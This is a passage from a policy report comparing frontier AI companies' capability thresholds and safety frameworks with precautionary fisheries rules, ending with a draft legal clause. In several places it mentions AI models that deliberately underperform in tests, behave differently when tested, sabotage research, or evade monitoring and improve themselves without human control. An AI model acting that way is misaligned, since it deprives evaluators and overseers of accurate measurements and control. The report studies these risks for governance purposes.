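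OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's summary of its 2025 update, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, forbids the company to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires such safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

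The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the evaluations and had not yet specified the responses to Critical capability. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in version 2 and left several other risks, including models that deliberately underperform in tests, for further research.

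Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels as those at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. The company uses early-warning evaluations to detect these levels in time, then assesses more broadly whether the risk is acceptable. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a second type of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers this an improvement, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

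More AI companies reserve the right to change their thresholds than promise to act on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies. All 12 provide for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

### The 2025 decisions to act on doubt

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards to a model because they could not rule out that it had reached a threshold for biological weapons.

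The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic could release a model with its standard protections, known as ASL-2, only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

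In one of Anthropic's tests, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4, without its usual safeguards, scored 63%. The higher score didn't show that a novice could carry out the plan. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models.

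Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, and called the decision precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2. For Opus 4, filters monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related requests. To make the model harder to steal, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise some kinds of access. It said it might remove or adjust the new protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. More than a year later, its policy commits it to maintaining or improving them.

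Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but loosening a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

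OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June it had warned that it expected some of its next models to reach the High level. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the answers were dangerous. OpenAI could also suspend users' accounts.

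Neither company moved its threshold. Each treated an inconclusive test as a reason for more protection, which is close to the principle in Article 6(2) of the Fish Stocks Agreement that a lack of information is no excuse for delay. The burden was modest, though, because both companies could still release their products.

### Doubt about the higher thresholds

In 2026 the same uncertainty began to affect thresholds for more dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had concluded that the model did not reach the threshold.

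On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal test results and expert assessments.

Webull reported the same month that Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for helping people obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but chose the higher one because of the uncertainty.

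In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with two earlier versions. Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on either an observed or an expected doubling.

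Allowing expectations is reasonable because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so waiting for proof would make the decision late. Anthropic admits in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not publish which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

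METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had also seen a private version, from which it calculated a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed.

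In Anthropic's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute each year. Doubling that rate would give two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), while multiplying it by 1.97 would give about a 76-fold increase. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two with confidence.

### Five versions of one threshold

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. The threshold for automated research has changed more than most of the others.

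| Date | What changed | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic added a threshold for speeding up AI research. | The original capability did not warrant those safeguards, and faster research could outpace safety testing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic split the new threshold into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress. | To clarify which safeguards each level requires |
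| February 2026 | Acceleration came to mean achieving two years of 2018–2024 progress in one. | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| April 2026 | The doubling had to be in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | Progress that AI had made much faster no longer counted if the overall rate was constant or slowing. | Such a trend might simply continue instead of accelerating |

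Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms. The July revision makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI. But the revision excluded one way of crossing the threshold, and it took effect only a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it.

The larger change was to what happens at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with plans, public reports and a few commitments that depend on competitors. For instance, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead at the automated-research threshold, it must delay development until it can make a strong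 case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace. That may be right, but it means Anthropic changed the policy because of competition, without having learned that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously risky but has not technically crossed a threshold. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing should not count.

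Anthropic slowed down in late November, which its policy allows whether or not a threshold requires it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

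### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) emphasises that the companies' commitments are voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, and plans for a ten-person oversight board.

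In December the White House set dates for the commitments. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Board reviews are to follow in January, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The standards cover how a company supervises its work, and the reported terms include no level of capability at which it must stop or add safeguards. Auditors could still make the companies' own thresholds more credible if the standards allow them to examine how a company decides that a model is below a threshold.

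### Comparison with paragraph 6

The table sets the AI thresholds beside the five parts of paragraph 6 of Annex II.

| | Condition | Duty to set a value | Source of the value | Extra monitoring | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex II, para. 6 | Poor or no information | Mandatory | Analogy permitted | Mandatory | As information improves |
| EU AI Act | None | The Act contains the number | Technology of 2023 | Testing and incident reports above the threshold | Commission must amend when necessary, with no deadline |
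| California SB 53 | None | The law contains the number, and large developers must define their own risk thresholds | A round number, ten times the EU's | Incident reports and regular assessments of internal use | Yearly recommendations from 1 January 2027; the Legislature decides |
| Anthropic | Doubt has been enough to trigger safeguards | Its own policy, and SB 53 | Judgements about threats, and comparison with human experts and past progress | Risk Reports every three to six months, some with outside review | Board approves; eight revisions since 2023 |
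| OpenAI | Doubt has been enough to trigger safeguards | Its own policy, and SB 53 | Judgements about pathways to severe harm | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Major rewrite in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Some safeguards start before a level is reached | Its own policy, and SB 53 | Judgements about severe risks | Early-warning evaluations | Three revisions since May 2024 |
| White House accord | None | No capability value in the reported terms | – | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | – |

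Both compute thresholds are provisional in the sense of Annex II, because legislators chose a rough proxy and provided for its revision in the law itself. The companies' thresholds are also provisional. A company can revise its description of the dangerous capability, as Anthropic did in July 2026, or its judgement of whether a model has that capability, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. Revising the description changes the reference point, while revising the judgement is like making a new estimate of a fish stock and comparing it with an unchanged limit. The accord has no reference point to revise unless the standards due in January supply one.

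## Whether the fisheries method fits AI capability thresholds

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit on AI training that has much in common with a provisional reference point (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The limit would be set on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. Pachocki extrapolated from recent models that "further transformative capabilities" would appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but said he didn't know what they would be. Developers would agree not to go below a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, and would then agree on the next limit.

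The rough proxy, the monitoring condition and the plan for later limits all have counterparts in paragraph 6 of Annex II. These parallels with fisheries, like the others below, are this report's inferences, as the AI sources argue for and against thresholds on other grounds.

### Naming a number in ignorance

AI companies, unlike states under paragraph 6, have sometimes declined to set a value because they knew too little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which described capabilities that could pose serious risks but had no clear threshold or clear safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep assessing these capabilities instead of setting provisional thresholds for them.

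In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, the company's chief executive and president endorsed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but no company can break a limit until its value is set.

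A bad number can also do harm, because developers will put their effort into whatever it doesn't measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), made this case against Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table shows his figures for four OpenAI models, as Faisal (2026) reported them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

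| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also argued that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he expected a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

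These are good objections to using loss alone, but not to setting some value. Kaplan wants companies to track loss together with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's rough proposal also led to evidence when, twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which companies normally keep secret. ICES's 20% precautionary buffer also began as a guess that scientists later tested. A provisional number can be useful before it is accurate, as long as someone is required to test it.

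Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their loss per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. ICES has the same problem with surveys, and compares each index only with its own past. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the trend within one family of models matters most at first. A provisional limit based on each company's own past would work, but it would favour whichever company is already ahead.

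### A margin that shrinks as tests improve

Several authors want developers to act while capability is still some way below the dangerous level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, for example, setting a threshold halfway to the level of human experts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes margins measured in computing power or in months. Making the margin depend on how accurate the measurement is, as the US fishery councils do with their buffer, would improve on both.

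Suppose a regulator measures ability by the length of the longest task a model can reliably finish, in hours of skilled human work, and sets the limit at 100 hours. A test gives the true value multiplied by a random error. The error is log-normal, so a result twice the true value is as likely as one half of it, and σ measures its typical size. The regulator accepts a 5% risk that a model exactly at the limit will go unnoticed. The developer must then act when the measured score reaches an action line:

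action line = limit × exp(−1.645σ)

This is the Pacific council's buffer formula with z set to −1.645, the value for a 5% risk. The last column of the table shows how often a model whose true ability is 40 hours, well below the limit, would still trigger the action.

| σ | One test in three is wrong by more than a factor of | Action line (hours) | Chance that a 40-hour model triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
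| 1 | 2.7 | 19 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 44 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 61 | 8% |

The limit stays at 100 hours throughout. Better tests raise the action line from 19% of the limit to 61%, and the developer of the 40-hour model faces far fewer false alarms. This would give companies a commercial reason to pay for accurate tests. The suggested margin of one half corresponds to a σ of about 0.42, which seems optimistic for tests this new.

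The example assumes a scale with a true zero, such as task length, where ratios are meaningful. Most capability scores aren't on such a scale. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and the index in Kaplan's comparison resembles IQ, so 19% of a score of 150 has no meaning. For scores like these, a regulator would instead subtract a margin in points. With a standard error of 4 points, the action line would be 6.6 points below the limit. Even then, nobody knows whether equal steps on the index add equal amounts of danger.

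It also assumes that tests are as likely to overestimate a model's ability as to underestimate it. But *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains that a tester who doesn't know the best way to prompt a model, or which tools to give it, will underestimate what it can do, so results are better treated as lower bounds. Models may also behave differently during tests. If tests measured only half of a model's true ability on average, the action line for a σ of 0.3 would have to fall from 61 hours to about 31.

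Repeating a test reduces random error but not this kind of bias, because every repeat misses the same prompting technique. A low σ from one team's repeated runs may therefore be misleading, and comparing results from separate teams would give a better estimate of σ.

Finally, the 5% applies to one test of one model. If ten companies each had a model exactly at the limit, with independent errors, the chance of missing at least one would be about 40%. For these reasons, a regulator should treat the formula's result as the smallest defensible margin.

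### Agreed action and permission to proceed

The part of the fisheries method that AI companies have adopted most fully is agreeing in advance what action to take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defence of such policies, argued that people take them seriously because they apply only when a model has a capability relevant to a clear harm.

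An if-then commitment is useless if people can't agree on whether its condition has been met. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends a threshold on which experts can reach consensus after seeing the results. Experts could not agree in 2026, when Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress was a factor of 2 and METR calculated 1.97. An action line would have avoided that dispute. Even with a σ of only 0.3, the line for a threshold of 2 would be about 1.2, so Anthropic would have had to act well before the estimate came close to 2.

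Antarctic toothfish boats may fish only if they tag fish, and OpenAI has proposed a comparable condition for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI describes its guidelines as early and expects them to change.

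One difficulty is that nobody may know what evidence would justify going ahead. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, wrote that there is no known way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that people are unlikely to find one soon. If he is right, requiring such evidence would either amount to a permanent ban or become a formality. But fishery managers rarely require proof of safety. In a new toothfish area, they allow a small catch and use it to improve their estimate of the stock. A developer could similarly pause a training run at intervals for tests, or restrict who may use the model and for what. This works only if each step is small enough that a mistake would be tolerable, which is easier to ensure when setting a catch limit than when training or releasing a model.

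### What fisheries have that AI lacks

Zhou and colleagues could compare 245 species when they related natural mortality to safe fishing rates. AI has only a few families of models, built by similar methods, and no record of catastrophes to show where the danger begins. According to *RSPs are pauses done right*, this matters less because most dangerous capabilities should be highly correlated, so measuring any of them should be enough. But a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Orange roughy were a similar exception, which scientists didn't recognise until they had measured the fish's age.

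The best reply is that Annex II permits analogy but doesn't require it, so the duty to set a value doesn't depend on having similar cases. Human experts also provide some similar cases. Governments know roughly what harm people with given skills have done, and a threshold that refers to human experts draws on that experience. The comparison is limited because, unlike a human expert, a model can be copied, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

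Scientists tested ICES's rules by simulating how fish stocks reproduce and decline, but there is no tested model of how an AI capability leads to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds are used as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside factors, such as who wants to cause harm and what defences exist. The same AI model would be more dangerous if companies that sell synthetic DNA stopped screening their customers. Google DeepMind's paper adds that thresholds can be abstract and turning them into suitable tests takes an enormous amount of threat modelling.

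*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) partly answers this by suggesting that regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set the capability threshold, because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risks. A simulation could also help regulators compare rules, as fishery simulations do, without predicting harm. It could assume some measurement error, a rate of progress and a delay before the developer responds, then count how often models pass the limit before anyone acts, but it would not show whether the limit itself was in the right place.

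Developers also hold most of the data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had to ask the company more than two dozen questions. Toothfish crews likewise hold most of the data on their fishery, so CCAMLR checks for specific kinds of cheating, such as tagging only small fish. A similar safeguard for a loss-based limit would be for outside evaluators to measure the loss themselves, on text the developer has not seen. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily raise its loss with little harm to the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to manipulate than most measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial.

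Such checks require access. Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Kaplan also supports the idea. Embedded evaluators would still depend on the company for much of what they see, whereas a research vessel conducts its own survey.

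Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the analogy. A 5% risk is tolerable for many fish stocks because a stock that falls below its limit can often recover. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot get them back. Regulators could respond by accepting less risk, such as 0.1%. The action line for the 100-hour limit would then be 40 hours with a σ of 0.3, and under 5 hours with a σ of 1, so a strict standard would stop almost everything if tests were poor. The standard would also depend on the far tail of the error distribution, which regulators would know least about.

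Davidmanheim thinks the right starting point is a full stop to all training until there are agreed rules. Amodei considers a stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and prefers to slow down. Fisheries law doesn't rule out a stop, since closing the fishery is the last step in Caddy's scheme. However, the method always accepts some chance of crossing the limit, so it provides no number for a harm that society can't accept at any probability. That decision needs another basis.

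### Capabilities that outrun the review

When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the 48 problems in one run, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

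The whole rise in scores took 14 months. ICES reviewed its rule for western Channel plaice two years after first using it, which was quick for a fishery. If a regulator had set a threshold on this benchmark at launch and reviewed it every two years, the rise would have ended before the first review. Scores on older tests took longer to climb. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023.

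A test that models have nearly maxed out is also of little use for finding a limit. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. If the next model also scores 100%, nobody can tell from the test how much more capable it is. Errors in the questions can make scores level off before they reach 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. None of this shows that dangerous abilities always grow as fast as maths scores. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes laboratory work that a maths test doesn't measure.

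Regulators can allow for progress between tests by dividing the action line by the growth they expect before the next one. If ability doubles every four months and a company tests every three months, ability may grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests. With a σ of 0.3, the action line for the 100-hour limit falls from 61 hours to 36. Monthly tests would raise it to 51 hours. Google DeepMind's paper warns that companies can't run evaluations constantly, so some such allowance is unavoidable.

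For short-lived fish such as sprat, ICES uses rules that react to the latest survey. AI regulators could likewise order a review whenever scores jump, without waiting for a scheduled date. Or they could slow the growth in capabilities. Amodei wants legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Faisal reports a related proposal from him that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. Evaluators could test the model during that time. In fisheries law, Article 6(6) similarly lets a new fishery grow only gradually.

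### Two fears about revision

People who distrust the companies expect provisional thresholds to loosen as soon as a model approaches them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that companies grade themselves by rules they can rewrite, and that OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases first. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two months later, safety advocates criticized a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the company would revise the draft.

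But people often learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it, so rewriting it then isn't necessarily a retreat. OpenAI's rewrite doesn't suggest that the company is doing less, because it came with new monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs.

Others worry that an early guess will become a lasting limit even if it proves unnecessary. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed for the possibility that, by the time a capability arrived, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the capability too. *Frontier AI Auditing* says thresholds should leave room for beneficial innovation. The long halt to toothfish fishing in Division 58.4.1 shows that disagreement alone can keep a restriction in place.

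A threshold based on guesswork can also become too lax over time. California's threshold is 10^26 training operations. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Leaving a threshold unchanged is therefore not a cautious default, and both camps have reason to want scheduled reviews.

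They disagree more deeply about competition. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it argues for shared rules so that careful companies aren't left behind. Competitive pressure is a fair reason for a company to depart from a limit that binds only itself, but it isn't evidence that the limit is wrong, because a rival's release doesn't make a model any safer. A company that goes ahead for that reason could announce a departure and leave the limit unchanged. When ministers set quotas above ICES's advice, the advice stays on record, which is why ClientEarth could count how often they did it.

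Comparing each model with those already available raises a similar problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many companies now judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the best model already released, it rises with every release. Ten successive models that each add 10% to the danger would multiply it by 2.6, and every one would pass. ICES fixes its index triggers to avoid this kind of drift.

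### A model clause

The draft clause below is for a law, though companies could adopt most of it by contract. Its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. If nobody can yet establish the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, the regulator shall set a provisional limit within 90 days, on the advice of an independent scientific panel.

The word "shall" comes from Annex II, which sets no deadline. The panel also decides whether the evidence is poor, so a company can't escape the duty by calling its own tests adequate. Panel members should have no financial interest in a developer. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and for national and international standards that complement each other. A panel serving several countries would suit that aim, but one country could start alone.

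> 2. The panel shall use the best evidence available, including trials with people, threat assessments and results from similar models. It shall publish its reasons, the test it has chosen and the results that would justify a higher limit.

The panel may keep individual test questions secret so that developers can't train for them. Stating in advance which results would justify a higher limit responds to Stein-Perlman's worry that nobody will know what counts as sufficient evidence. If the panel can't describe any such result, it should say so, because the limit is then a ban.

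> 3. When a model's score reaches the action line, its developer must immediately apply the safeguards in the schedule. The action line is the limit × exp(−1.645σ), divided by the growth expected before the next test.

The schedule lists the safeguards beforehand, so nobody negotiates them while a finished model awaits release. The panel estimates σ by comparing separate teams' results and sets a minimum σ for new tests, as the Pacific council does for poorly known stocks. For irreversible harms, the panel should replace 1.645 with a larger number. Better tests raise the action line without changing the limit.

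> 4. Above the action line, the developer may continue to train or use the model only while evaluators chosen by the regulator have access similar to an employee's and test the model every month. This permission expires after six months unless the regulator renews it.

This is the toothfish rule, in which permission depends on collecting data. Because only the permission expires and the limit stays in place, a failure to agree would stop the work, unlike in the Antarctic krill fishery.

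> 5. The panel shall review the limit every six months, and within 30 days of a serious incident or of any model scoring above 90% on the chosen test. It shall respond to any new evidence that a developer submits. The limit stays in force until the panel replaces it.

A score above 90% triggers a review because the test will soon stop distinguishing between models. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the six-monthly reviews would have fallen in January and July 2026, and Astra's score would have prompted a third in the autumn. The duty to respond to new evidence lets developers challenge a limit they think no longer serves its purpose.

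> 6. The panel may raise the limit only if two teams independent of the developer confirm new evidence that meets the standard published under paragraph 2. The panel may not treat competitors' conduct as evidence.

One encouraging result is not enough to justify relaxing the limit, just as one good survey is a poor reason to raise a fishing quota. If competition makes the limit unworkable, the government can grant a public exemption with an end date while keeping the limit on record.

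> 7. The panel may lower the limit based on one credible finding, with immediate effect. The lower limit lapses after 90 days unless a second team confirms the finding.

Tightening a limit requires less proof than loosening one because Article 6(2) of the Fish Stocks Agreement requires more caution when information is worse. US states could still adopt stricter limits. Amodei thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a lower limit lapses, the previous limit applies again, so a false alarm delays developers by at most 90 days and never leaves the capability without a limit.
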